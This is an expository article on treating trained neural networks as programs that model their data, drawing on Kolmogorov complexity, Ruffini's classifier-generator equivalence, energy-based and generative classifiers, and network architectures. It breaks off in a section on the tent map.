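# Trained neural networks as programs that encode models of their data

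## What do "model", "program" and "trained network" mean here?

An artificial neural network is a list of numbers, called weights, together with a fixed procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights. We can treat the trained network as a program, and a compact program that generates or recognises a body of data as a model of that data. This framing comes from Ruffini's technical note *Models, Networks and Algorithmic Complexity* (2016), which he wrote for cognitive neuroscience to give precise definitions for a theory of consciousness that relies heavily on the word "model". The note argues from definitions and contains no experiments on trained networks. Those experiments came mostly from interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work internally.

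The addition table for the digits 0 to 9 has 100 entries. One program stores all 100 answers and looks up the entry for row *a* and column *b*. Another program adds *a* to *b*. Both give the same answer for every entry in the table, so testing them on those entries can't tell them apart. But given 12 + 7, the adding program returns 19, while the stored table has no row 12.

A network that gets all 100 entries right could resemble either program, or something in between, and its behavior on inputs outside its training data depends on which it resembles. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, make the same point with tic-tac-toe. A program could predict every next board perfectly from a stored list of move sequences, but they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. They add that the crucial question in such disputes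 is often whether high performance could carry over to cases unlike those tested.

### Programs, data and length

A program is a finite text in a fixed language that a machine follows step by step. A dataset is a string of bits, once someone has chosen a format. A picture of 1000 by 1000 pixels at 24 bits per pixel is a string of 24 million bits. The addition table, read row by row with five bits per answer, is a string of 500 bits.

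The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the string and then halts:

$$K(x) = \min\{\, l(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

where $U$ is the machine that runs the programs and $l(p)$ is the length of program $p$. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give a string of 10,000 ones as an easy case. A loop prints it, and the only part of the loop that grows with the string is the count, which takes about 14 bits. The first million digits of π also have a short program, although they look patternless. Coin tosses do not: fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, whatever the method.

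The definition depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. If one language can run a compiler for another, any program in the second becomes a program in the first once the compiler is added to it. So for any two general-purpose languages the complexities satisfy $|K_1(x) - K_2(x)| \le C$, where $C$ depends on the languages and not on $x$. This difference hardly matters for long strings, but it can matter a great deal for short ones because the theorem doesn't limit the size of $C$, a problem raised in *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012). For the addition table, for example, the adding program is far shorter than 500 bits in a language with a built-in plus sign. In a very bare language, where addition has to be defined from scratch, the stored list might be shorter. The ambiguity goes away as the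 table grows. For all numbers below 1000, the stored answers take 11 million bits, while the adding program needs only a few more bits for the new limit.

A second problem is that no program can compute $K(x)$ for every string $x$. Finding the shortest program would require running all the shorter candidates, but some never halt, and no general procedure can identify which ones. We can find an upper bound by writing a program that outputs $x$ or by running an ordinary compressor such as gzip, but we generally can't prove that no shorter program exists. Ruffini avoids this problem by restricting the language to programs that always halt, such as those whose loops repeat a fixed number of times, but this may miss a shorter program in a richer language.

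Real data rarely follow a rule exactly, and this is where the *two-part description* comes in: a rule, followed by whatever the rule leaves open. Grünwald and Vitányi's example is a record of observations of the planets. One part of the description contains the laws of gravity and the settings of the observation, and the other accounts for the measurement errors. In symbols,

$$K(x) = \min_{T,\,p}\{\, K(T) + l(p) : T(p) = x \,\} + O(1)$$

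where $T$ is the rule, $p$ is the remainder, and $O(1)$ is a constant that does not depend on $x$. Suppose the addition table has three misprints. A good description gives the rule for adding and then lists the exceptions, at about 12 bits each: seven to locate the entry and five for the wrong value.

The formula alone does not determine how much of the description belongs in the rule. For a string of $n$ bits with a 0 in every odd position and coin tosses in the even ones, the rule "odd positions are 0" leaves $n/2$ bits of remainder. A "rule" that spells out the entire string leaves no remainder, and the total length is the same up to a constant. Grünwald and Vitányi choose the simplest rule among those that reach the shortest total, which keeps the coin tosses out of the rule. The analogous worry for a network is that it has learned the accidents of its training data along with the pattern.

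### A model as a program that generates data

Ruffini defines a *model* of a dataset as any program that generates it, and the *optimal model* as the shortest such program. His examples show how broad the definition is. A file compressed with the Lempel-Ziv-Welch method, which replaces repeated substrings with short references, is a model of the original file when combined with its decompressor. It may be a poor model, as it is for the digits of π, which have no repetitions for the method to exploit. A simulator that computes the motion of gas particles from their starting positions and velocities is a model of that motion. Maxwell's equations are a model of electromagnetic data when combined with boundary conditions and a method of solving them, since equations alone don't generate data.

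Networks that only recognise things, such as pictures of hands, also count as models, because one can run such a network on every possible picture and keep the ones it accepts.

Under this definition, the stored addition table is also a model, as is any program of the form "print the following bits". So the claim that a network contains a model of its data means little unless we add that the model is much shorter than the data. A program that short can't simply print the data, so it must exploit some regularity in them.

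Some also argue that shorter programs are more trustworthy on new cases. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, traces this argument to Ray Solomonoff's theory of universal induction, in which each extra bit of length halves a program's prior probability. Among programs that fit the same data, the short ones then have most of the probability. This argument again depends on the choice of language. With a finite amount of data, one can pick a language in which almost any favoured program is short, so the argument needs an independent reason to consider the language natural.

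### The networks

A *feedforward* network passes its input through a fixed series of layers:

$$h^{(0)} = x, \qquad h^{(l)} = \phi\big(W^{(l)} h^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\big), \qquad f(x) = h^{(n)}$$

Each layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a table of weights $W$, adds a list of constants $b$ (the biases, which training also sets), and applies a nonlinear function $\phi$ to each result. A common choice for $\phi$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Without $\phi$, the layers together would be equivalent to a single linear layer.

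A *simple recurrent* network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector, the *hidden state*, from each step to the next. Jeffrey Elman introduced this form in 1990. The survey *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023) gives the update of the hidden state, and Ohio State University's *Recurrent Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, adds the output:

$$h_t = \sigma\big(W_{\text{in}}\, x_t + W_{\text{rec}}\, h_{t-1} + b\big), \qquad y_t = \sigma\big(W_{\text{out}}\, h_t\big)$$

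The same weights apply at every step, so a network with a fixed set of weights can process a sequence of any length. The hidden state passes information from one step to the next. If the task is to add two long numbers column by column, for example, it only has to pass on the carry.

Simple recurrent networks have trouble learning connections across many steps, because the signal that adjusts the weights tends to shrink towards zero (or blow up) as it travels back through the sequence. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the *long short-term memory* network, or LSTM, in 1997 to deal with the shrinking. It keeps a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and controls it with gates. In the form that Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, give, with the weights written out:

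$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W_c[x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_c) && \text{candidate value}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t && \text{cell state}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
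\end{aligned}
$$

Here $[x_t, h_{t-1}]$ is the current input joined to the previous hidden state, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate sets how much of the candidate value is added, and the output gate sets how much of the cell state passes to the hidden state. A stored value stays unchanged when the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, and the candidate value replaces it when those settings are reversed.

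Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) recount in *LSTM* that the original LSTM had no forget gate, which was added later so that the network could reset its own memory. They compared eight variants across 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music, and found that the forget gate and the final squashing of the cell state were the most critical parts. LSTMs led in text generation until 2017, when, according to Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024) in *xLSTM*, transformers began to outpace them at scale.

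A *transformer* adds self-attention, which gives each position in a sequence a mixture of the contents of the other positions, weighted by how relevant each is computed to be. Because no hidden state has to be passed along step by step, training can process all positions at once, though the computation attention requires grows with the square of the sequence's length.

### Training, and who writes the program

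Training usually starts from random weights. A training algorithm runs the network on examples, measures the error $E$ between its outputs and the desired ones, works out how $E$ would respond to a small change in each weight $w$, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

with $\eta$ a small step size. It then repeats this, often millions of times. People choose the architecture, the data and the measure of error. Nobody writes the steps by which the finished network gets from input to output, as OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) stresses.

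The finished network is still literally a program, because a short interpreter for the architecture, plus the list of weights, is a text that a machine can run. Musat uses this conversion as a step in a proof. But the text may be much longer than needed to describe what the network does. The length of an ordinary program is easy to measure, but it is much less clear how to measure the complexity of the function that a network computes. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) aims to close this gap.

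### Function, program, model

People who say that a network "has learned addition" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the network *computes a function*, meaning it gives the right output for each input. We can check this by looking at its outputs, but only for the inputs we try.

A stronger claim is that the network *implements a particular program* for that function, with intermediate steps that match the program's. *Zoom In* (2020), an early manifesto of interpretability in the journal Distill, makes a claim of this kind: *Zoom In* (2020) holds that meaningful algorithms can be found in a network's weights by studying the connections between neurons. A tiny case from the textbook section *Feedforward Neural Networks* shows why outputs cannot settle the matter. The task is "if *x* then *y* else *z*", where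 each input is 0 or 1. Weights chosen by hand give

$$h_1 = \text{relu}(x + y - 1), \quad h_2 = \text{relu}(-x + z), \quad \text{out} = \sigma(-5 + 10h_1 + 10h_2)$$

which reads off easily: $h_1$ detects "*x* and *y*", $h_2$ detects "*z* and not *x*", and either one turns the output on. Training a network of the same shape on all eight cases produced

$$h_1 = \text{relu}(2.47x + 0.0000236y - 2.74z + 2.74)$$
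$$h_2 = \text{relu}(3.62x + 4.01y + 0.228z - 3.84)$$
$$\text{out} = \sigma(-4.42h_1 + 6.64h_2 + 4.95)$$

Both networks are within about 1% of the right answer in every case, but the trained one computes its answer differently. Its output is on by default, $h_1$ switches it off unless *x* is 0 and *z* is 1, and $h_2$ switches it back on when *x* and *y* are both 1.

The difference appears on inputs outside the eight cases. When *x* is 1 and *y* is 0.5, the value of *z* should not matter, because *x* is true. The hand-built network outputs 0.5 whatever *z* is, but the trained network's equations give 0.002 when *z* is 0 and 0.999 when *z* is 1. To support a claim about the program, one therefore has to examine the network's internals, and preferably change internal values to see whether the output responds as it would if the network ran that program (the idea behind *causal abstraction*).

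The third claim is that the network *encodes a model of what produced the data*. This can be false even when we know exactly which program the network implements, because the program may be a stored list. Ruffini gives the examples of a compressed recording of the particles in a gas and a simulator of the gas. Both can generate the same record, so both are models of the record in his sense, but the decompressor contains fragments of the file that happened to repeat, while the simulator contains positions and velocities. Li and colleagues reserve the term *world model* for something like the simulator's contents, an internal state from which a simple function, such as a linear one, recovers the state of the process behind the data. They require the function to be simple because an unrestricted one could compute the process's state itself.

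The last two claims are nearly the same for the addition table, since addition produced the table, but they differ greatly for most data. Even with handwritten digits, as Li and colleagues remark, the process behind the data is people writing with pens on paper, and nobody can write that process down as a program to compare with the network.

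## How can a classifier and a generator encode the same model?

A network that recognises hands takes in a picture of, say, 24 million bits and outputs a single bit. Ruffini calls this a *class function*, which outputs 1 for members of a class and 0 for everything else. He calls a program that draws hands a *generating function*, which turns a short list of parameters into a member of the class, in this case a 24-million-bit picture. He argues that both can encode the same model, because a short piece of extra code turns either one into the other.

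### The two conversions

His data are a stack of pictures of a rotating and flexing hand, in random order. A simple program made the pictures, so the stack has a short description. The description contains the generating function $g(\theta)$, which draws the hand for parameters $\theta$ such as position, rotation and shape, along with a list of parameter values, one set for each picture, and a list of backgrounds. The lists follow no rule, so everything in the description about hands in general is in $g$.

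A classifier built from $g$ can run $g$ on every allowed setting of the parameters and every background, then output 1 if any of the drawings equals the picture $x$ and 0 otherwise. It can also use a single background $b_0$ and output 1 when some drawing is close enough to $x$, $\lVert g(\theta, b_0) - x \rVert < \epsilon$.

We can also turn the classifier $f$ into a generator by running it on every possible picture, as before, and numbering the ones it accepts. Given the number 1,000 as its parameter, the generator returns the thousandth picture on the list. It draws the same pictures as $g$, but its parameter is only a position on the list. A small change of angle in $g$ turns the hand slightly, whereas pictures 1,000 and 1,001 might show a fist and an open palm.

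Each conversion adds little more than a loop and a comparison, so the shortest class function and the shortest generating function for the same set of pictures differ in length by at most a constant. Ruffini extends the argument to recurrent networks, where settling into a particular pattern of activity corresponds to an output of 1, and to LSTMs that recognise a spoken word regardless of who says it.

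### Separating the rule from the accidents

Suppose a 500-bit program draws black-and-white pictures of a hand, each 8 by 8 pixels, or 64 bits. The hand has four fingers, each folded or extended, which makes 16 poses. It can appear at any of 64 positions, wrapping around at the edges, and in any of four orientations, a quarter-turn apart. If all the pictures differ, there are 16 × 64 × 4 = 4,096 of them, so 12 bits are enough to pick one.

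| Description of the stack | Length in bits |
|---|---|
| Every pixel of every picture | 4,096 × 64 = 262,144 |
| The program, plus the random order of the stack | 500 + log₂(4,096!) ≈ 43,750 |
| The program alone, when the order is already known | about 500 |

Almost all of the 43,750 bits record the order in which the pictures happen to lie, which has nothing to do with hands. For an unfamiliar dataset it would be much harder to say which bits belong to the rule. Ruffini uses the *Kolmogorov structure function* for this:

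$$\Phi_k(D) = \min_{S}\{\, \log_2 |S| : D \in S,\ K(S) \le k \,\}$$

Here $S$ is a set of possible datasets, and $K(S)$ is the length of the shortest program that lists the set. $\Phi_k(D)$ is the value of $\log_2 |S|$ for the smallest set that contains the data $D$ and can be described in $k$ bits. Picking $D$ out of $S$ takes $\log_2 |S|$ bits, so $k + \Phi_k(D)$ is the length of a two-part description of $D$, with a rule that specifies the set and a remainder that identifies $D$ within it.

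With almost no bits, the smallest set we can describe contains every string of the right length, so $\Phi$ is 262,144. With 500 bits we can describe the set of all orderings of the 4,096 hands, and $\Phi$ falls to about 43,250. Each of those 500 bits lowers $\Phi$ by more than 400 on average, but each further bit lowers it by only one. For example, specifying which picture comes first takes 12 bits and reduces the number of possible orderings by a factor of 4,096, which lowers $\Phi$ by 12. At about 43,750 bits the set contains only the actual stack, and $\Phi$ is 0. The bend at 500 bits, which Ruffini writes as $k^*$, is where the description of the rule is complete.

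Andrey Kolmogorov proposed the function in 1974 and left only a few lines about it in writing. Vereshchagin and Vitányi later worked out its properties in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*. They proved that, for each limit $k$, the smallest set is a best explanation of the data among those within the limit, and that this holds with certainty, not just with high probability. They also showed that nearly any descending curve is the structure function of some data. A sharp bend is therefore a special feature of data like the hand stack, and other data may have no clear point where the rule ends. No program can find the bend for all data, and we know where it is in the hand stack only because we made the stack ourselves. Ruffini suggests compressing a stack in many orders and looking for the part of the compressed program that stays the same. This requires a compressor good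 enough to find the rule.

He then defines the complexity of a class function as the complexity of its stack when the order is given:

$$K[f] = K(D_f \mid \text{ordering}) \approx k^*$$

For the toy hands this is about 500 bits. An arbitrary set of 4,096 pictures would take about 219,000 bits to specify, so the rule makes the class several hundred times cheaper to describe. (Ruffini's *implementation efficiency* divides $K[f]$ by the length of the network that computes $f$.)

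### Invariances, and why the full group is too large

Ruffini also describes the same model by what leaves the classifier's answer unchanged. An *invariance* of $f$ is a rearrangement $T$ of all possible pictures that sends every hand to a hand and every non-hand to a non-hand. Doing one invariance after another gives an invariance, and each can be undone, so together they form a group. Ruffini proves that this group determines $f$ except for the labels. Two pictures get the same output exactly when some invariance carries one to the other, so the group divides the pictures into the same two blocks as $f$ does, but doesn't determine which label each block gets. With ten classes, such as the ten digits, specifying the labels takes $\log_2 10!$, or about 22 bits.

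But the theorem holds for any class. If we replace the 4,096 hands with 4,096 pictures of random pixels, the group of invariances has the same size, 4,096! × (2⁶⁴ − 4,096)!, and the same structure. Describing which pictures this group mixes takes about 219,000 bits, as many as listing the class. The full group contains only the same information as the class function, so it can't explain why hands have a short description and random pictures don't.

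The explanation must come from a smaller group with a short description. In the toy example, three moves (one pixel right, one pixel down, a quarter-turn) combine into 256 transformations, which turn one picture of an open palm into all 256 pictures of it. The same moves would work equally well on pictures of feet, so a generator needs both the moves and something to apply them to.

Ruffini's later work takes this route. Ruffini, Castaldo and Vohryzek (2025), in *Structured Dynamics in the Algorithmic Agent*, acknowledge that the largest group for pictures of cats consists of all their permutations, and they restrict attention to *Lie groups*. These are groups of continuous transformations, such as rotations, in which many tiny steps build up the large ones:

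$$\gamma = \lim_{n \to \infty}\Big(1 + \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_k \theta_k T_k\Big)^{n} = \exp\Big(\sum_k \theta_k T_k\Big)$$

Each $T_k$ is a basic direction of change, and $\theta_k$ sets how far to go in it. Repeating a small step corresponds to a loop in a program, and combining different steps corresponds to nested loops. In *Compositional Symmetry as Compression*, Ruffini (2025) calls a generating function a *Lie generative model* if it produces every picture by applying such a transformation to one reference picture, $I = \gamma \cdot I_0$. He allows transformations that apply only over part of the range (a *pseudogroup*), because a single set of global transformations may not fit a complicated space of parameters.

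Ruffini illustrates the idea with an animated cat in the 3D software Blender. The controls come in layers that cover the camera, body, limbs, face, fur and lighting. The ranges he gives add up to between 55 and 100 numbers per picture, far fewer than the number of pixels. The paper contains no experiments, and Ruffini concedes that the approach may fail when the parameter space is very complex.

Smoothness alone does not rule out lookup tables like the stored addition table, although Ruffini and colleagues require the generating function to be smooth for that purpose. A smooth curve can pass through any finite list of pictures, and moving along the curve is then a continuous transformation with one parameter that reaches them all. The description of the curve still contains the table. To exclude it, the basic directions $T_k$ must have short descriptions too, as rotations and shifts do. Symmetry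 is then a plausible explanation of why natural pictures have short programs, but ruling out tables still depends on program length.

Some evidence suggests that trained networks acquire such symmetries. If a classifier is insensitive to rotation, the small change that a slight rotation makes to the input must disappear before it reaches the output, and this constrains the weights. LieGG, a method that Moskalev and colleagues published in 2022, uses a trained network's responses to find its symmetries. It builds a matrix from the network's inputs and outputs and searches for directions in which the network barely responds. Ruffini and colleagues report that it recovered rotation on rotated handwritten digits. This is an easy case, because the experimenters had put the rotations into the data.

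### Length is not running time

In the toy example, turning the generator into a classifier takes at most 4,096 drawings per picture. Turning the classifier into a generator means testing all 2⁶⁴ possible pictures, which would take about 585 years at a billion per second. Both searches are infeasible for realistic pictures. Ruffini counts about 10¹¹⁶ views of a rigid hand, using 64 bits for each of the six numbers that fix its position and rotation, and the number of possible pictures has over seven million digits.

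Cleverer conversions exist for particular classes, but probably not for all of them. A function and its inverse have the same Kolmogorov complexity up to a constant, but Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that when running time is limited, a short program for one doesn't guarantee a short program for the other. The *pseudorandom generators* of cryptography show how large the difference can be. Such a generator is a short, fast program that stretches a small random seed into a long string, and no fast test can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses. If the class is the set of its possible outputs, the generating function is short and fast, but no fast classifier can exist, because it would accept every output and reject almost every string of coin tosses, making it a fast test of the kind the definition excludes.

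The opposite case uses a *one-way function* $h$, which is easy to compute but hard to invert, so checking whether $h(x)$ equals a given $y$ is quick but finding such an $x$ is slow. Both cases assume that one-way functions exist, as modern cryptography does.

A network that recognises hands may determine the set of all hand pictures without giving anyone a practical way to generate one. Finzi and colleagues account for this in their definition of a probabilistic model under a time limit, which requires the program both to draw samples and to compute the probability of a given string, each within the limit. They define the complexity of image classification separately, since predicting a label from an image doesn't require the information needed to generate the image.

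### A nearly perfect classifier accepts mostly noise

Even with unlimited time, converting a classifier into a generator would require a classifier that makes almost no mistakes, because the conversion runs the classifier on every possible picture, not only on those a camera might take.

There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, a common size for handwritten digits. If a classifier for the digit 3 wrongly accepts one in a billion of these, the list of pictures it accepts contains about 10²²⁷ pictures of noise. Even if there were 10¹⁰⁰ genuine pictures of a 3, it would take about 10¹²⁷ random picks from the list to expect one. The toy hands have the same problem on a smaller scale. At one error in a billion, the list would contain 4.5 million false pictures for each hand. An even mix of genuine and false pictures would require an error rate of about one in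 4.5 × 10¹⁵, which is too low for any ordinary test set to reveal.

The problem gets worse if the classifier tolerates errors, as most people would if a picture of a hand had a few wrong pixels. If it allows up to three wrong pixels out of 64, it also accepts up to 43,744 speckled versions of each clean picture, and about 95% of these have three wrong pixels. A picture chosen at random from the list would therefore nearly always have as many wrong pixels as the classifier allows.

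None of this refutes the equivalence. The network exactly computes the class function of the class of inputs it accepts, and the list is a generator for that class, but that class differs from the class of hands.

Published attacks on image classifiers show that real networks accept such pictures. Nguyen and colleagues fooled classifiers with unrecognisable patterns in 2015, as *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) recalls. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) describes the same effect in CLIP, a family of OpenAI networks that represents images and captions as vectors and places matching pairs close together. Adjusting an image's pixels to bring its vector closer to a caption's usually produces an almost perfect match, but the image looks like noise. These searches show that high-scoring noise exists and is easy to find, but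 they reveal little about the proportion of noise in the whole list because they target pictures with high scores.

Fort and Whitaker also found a way to avoid the noise. They represent the image as a sum of layers at resolutions from 1 by 1 up to 224 by 224 pixels and adjust all the layers at once, while adding random shifts and pixel noise. After 100 steps, they get a recognisable image of a volcano, or of Cambridge on a winter night, without training a generator. They conclude that discriminative networks contain much more generative knowledge than people had thought.

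This is the best evidence that the conversion can work in practice, at least for a network trained on captions as rich as CLIP's. The layered form of the image takes only a few lines of code, and the rest of what distinguishes a volcano from a street comes from CLIP. Without the layered form, though, the same network and caption produce noise. CLIP's score alone therefore doesn't determine which pictures are natural, and some assumption about what natural pictures look like has to be added. The method also worked badly with some versions of CLIP, and the two authors couldn't see why.

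### What a classifier leaves open about the data

Ruffini's argument concerns sets of pictures. A generator in practical use also determines how often each picture appears. One program might draw all 4,096 toy hands equally often, and another might draw fists 99% of the time. Both correspond to the same class function. In terms of probabilities,

$$p(x, y) = p(y \mid x)\, p(x)$$

where $x$ is the picture and $y$ its label. A classifier gives the probability of a label for a given picture, $p(y \mid x)$. It says nothing about $p(x)$, the probability of the picture itself, so many different generators fit one classifier.

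One reply is that an ordinary classifier already contains a $p(x)$, if one reads its outputs differently. A classifier first computes a number $f_y(x)$, called a *logit*, for each class, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, use the same logits for both quantities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f_{y'}(x)}}, \qquad p(x) = \frac{\sum_{y} e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}$$

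The constant $Z$ is a sum over all possible pictures, which nobody can compute for pictures of realistic size, but it cancels in the ratio of two pictures' probabilities. The quantity $-\log \sum_y e^{f_y(x)}$ is the picture's *energy*, and the model assigns higher probability to pictures with lower energy.

This reading is always available, but for a classifier trained in the usual way, the resulting $p(x)$ is arbitrary. Suppose the logits for two classes are 3 and 1 on one picture, and 13 and 11 on another. The class probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 both times, because they depend only on the difference between the logits, but the second picture is about 22,000 times as probable as the first under this reading. Adding a suitable number to all the logits of each picture could give the same classifier practically any $p(x)$. Ordinary training rewards only correct labels, so it doesn't determine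 which $p(x)$ the classifier ends up with.

Grathwohl and colleagues therefore trained their network to raise $\log p(y \mid x)$ and $\log p(x)$ together. Raising $\log p(x)$ requires samples from the network's current $p(x)$, which they get by starting from an existing sample or random pixels and moving the picture towards lower energy in small steps, adding a little noise each time. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their joint energy-based model (JEM) classified 92.9% of pictures correctly, and a standard classifier 95.8%. On a common measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones, where lower is better, JEM scored 38.4 and the best dedicated generator in their comparison scored 25.3.

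So one network can do both jobs, though it does each somewhat less well. *Joint Flow Matching* (2026), which proposes a different kind of shared network for generation and classification, still describes the samples of JEMs as worse than those of dedicated generators and the slow sampling as a bottleneck. Nearly all the tests have used images, according to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026). Modelling $p(x)$ gives only limited protection against deliberately misleading inputs. In *Your Classifier Can Do More*, Diao and Hong (2025) found JEMs far less robust than classifiers trained on such inputs. They improved robustness by adding misleading images to the joint training, while keeping accuracy close to the original and generation comparable to that of other JEMs.

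Chang Ortega and colleagues tested how much the training goal matters in the same kind of network. They trained 11 versions with the same architecture and data, ranging from pure classification to pure generation, and compared them with people on six benchmarks, including judgments of gloss, uncertainty about ambiguous pictures, and whether shape or texture decides what an object is. The versions responded differently, and the closest match to people was never the pure classifier or the pure generator. Resembling people is different from encoding the right class, but the result shows that training a network to label pictures and training it to generate them lead to different networks, even though two programs for the same ideal class may be interchangeable in theory.

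### Generators at work as classifiers

Converting a generator into a classifier has worked better, because a practical method can replace the exhaustive search. By Bayes' rule, $p(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$. With a generator for each class, or one generator that takes the class as an input, we can find which class makes the given picture most probable.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, do this with *diffusion models*, networks that learn to remove noise from pictures and can then generate new ones from pure noise. To classify a picture $x$, they add random noise $\epsilon$ to get a noisy version $x_t$, and have the network estimate the noise once for each possible class. They repeat this with many samples of noise and choose the class with the lowest average error:

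$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y}\ \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon, t}\big[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \epsilon \rVert^2\big]$$

Classifying a picture this way takes many runs of the network, where an ordinary classifier needs one, but far fewer than trying every possible drawing would take. For text, the generator is a transformer that produces a passage after a marker for its class, and classifying a passage takes one run per class.

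They compared these generative classifiers with ordinary ones trained in four different ways, using five datasets in which a misleading cue usually appears with the right answer. In Waterbirds, for example, most water birds appear in front of water. The harder tests measure accuracy on the group of cases where it is lowest, under new conditions such as slides from a hospital not in the training data, or both. The table gives accuracy in percent. For the ordinary classifiers, each column shows the best result from the four methods.

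| Dataset | Usual test: ordinary | Usual test: generative | Harder test: ordinary | Harder test: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds) | 90.8 | 96.8 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 94.1 | 91.2 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 52.1 | 62.8 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 90.6 | 79.8 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

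The generative classifiers did better on all five harder tests, though only barely on CelebA, and they did clearly worse on the usual test for CivilComments. Li, Kumar and Pathak attribute the advantage to training. A classifier can get most of its training pictures right by using the water, so training then does little to make it learn about the bird, whereas a generator has to produce both. The networks also differed in architecture, so the training goal may not account for the whole difference. But the Waterbirds result casts doubt on the idea that a classifier with high accuracy must have learned the class, because an ordinary classifier could be right 90% of the time on the usual test and still have learned mostly about backgrounds.

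Choosing among given classes is easier than the task in Ruffini's argument, where the class function must also reject everything that belongs to no class. A generator's $p(x)$ can fail badly at rejecting such inputs. Grathwohl and colleagues tested whether networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles gave those photographs a higher probability than pictures of house numbers. Glow, a generator that can compute $p(x)$ exactly, did so in only about 5% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Their own model, JEM, did so in 67%. So a generator can produce passable pictures from its class and still assign higher probability to pictures of something else.

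### Networks that generate directly

Many networks are generators without conversion. An *autoencoder* consists of an encoder, which reduces a picture to a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from them. The decoder is a generating function $g(\theta)$ in Ruffini's sense. A recurrent network also generates sequences directly if it predicts the next item and takes that prediction as its next input. Neither network has to search a list of all possible outputs, so neither returns noise because a classifier would accept it, although a poorly trained generator can still produce noise.

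With the encoder, the decoder can also be used as a fast classifier. Instead of trying every $\theta$, the classifier runs the decoder on the $\theta$ that the encoder computes from the picture, and accepts the picture if the output is close to it. Ruffini and colleagues suggest using an autoencoder of cat pictures this way to detect pictures that don't fit. The test works only if the autoencoder reconstructs other pictures badly, which training on cats alone doesn't guarantee.

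The most literal case is a network fitted to a single image. It takes a pixel's coordinates as input and returns the pixel's colour, so running it on every coordinate produces the picture. This case involves no classes or probabilities, and the network's length can be compared directly with the length of the data. A large colour picture takes 24 million bits, while a network with 10,000 weights of 16 bits each takes 160,000. If a network of that size reproduces the picture exactly, it is a model of the picture in Ruffini's sense and is about 150 times shorter than the pixels. If it reproduces the picture only roughly, the corrections also count towards the length.

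## Which programs can feedforward, recurrent and LSTM networks carry out?

A dataset with a short program may not have a small network, because architectures differ in which programs they can express briefly. Ruffini treats each architecture as a programming language. In a feedforward network, each layer is one step in which all its units compute at once, and the number of layers fixes the number of steps in advance. A recurrent network loops by repeating the same step. Ruffini compares deep networks to programs whose loops run a fixed number of times, and recurrent networks to programs that can also loop until some condition holds.

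Theorems about architectures usually describe what a network can compute with the best possible weights. Training may not find those weights, so claims about what a network learns need separate evidence.

### The hierarchy conjecture

Ruffini conjectures that recurrent networks can implement certain functions most compactly, followed by deep networks and then *shallow* ones, which have a single hidden layer. In terms of implementation efficiency,

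$$\frac{K[f]}{l(N_{\text{recurrent}})} \;\ge\; \frac{K[f]}{l(N_{\text{deep}})} \;\ge\; \frac{K[f]}{l(N_{\text{shallow}})}$$

He has in mind functions that have a short program but produce data that an ordinary compressor compresses poorly. One of his examples is Rule 110, which updates a row of black and white cells using a table of eight entries. A very short program can repeat the rule many times, yet the rows look irregular. He expects the gaps between the architectures to widen as the compressed size of the data outgrows the length of the program.

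His proof sketch begins with what each architecture can compute. Feedforward networks correspond to programs with fixed loops, while recurrent networks are *Turing complete*, meaning that with suitable weights they can run any program. He then argues that removing part of a programming language can only lengthen the shortest program. Finally, a short program can produce a lot of irregular-looking data only by reusing earlier results many times, which requires a loop or many layers.

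The starting point contributes little, because all three architectures can compute every function on a finite set of pictures, as Ruffini acknowledges. Only the lengths of their programs can differ. The argument about losing part of a language is sound but limited. A shallow network is a deep one with a single hidden layer, and a recurrent network can imitate a deep one by giving each layer its own units and running for one step per layer. This shows that the richer architecture never needs to be much larger, but we need an example to show that it can be smaller.

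### Folding the line

The *tent map* on the numbers from 0 to 1 takes two ReLU units:

$$T(x) = 2\,\text{relu}(x) - 4\,\text{relu}\big(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

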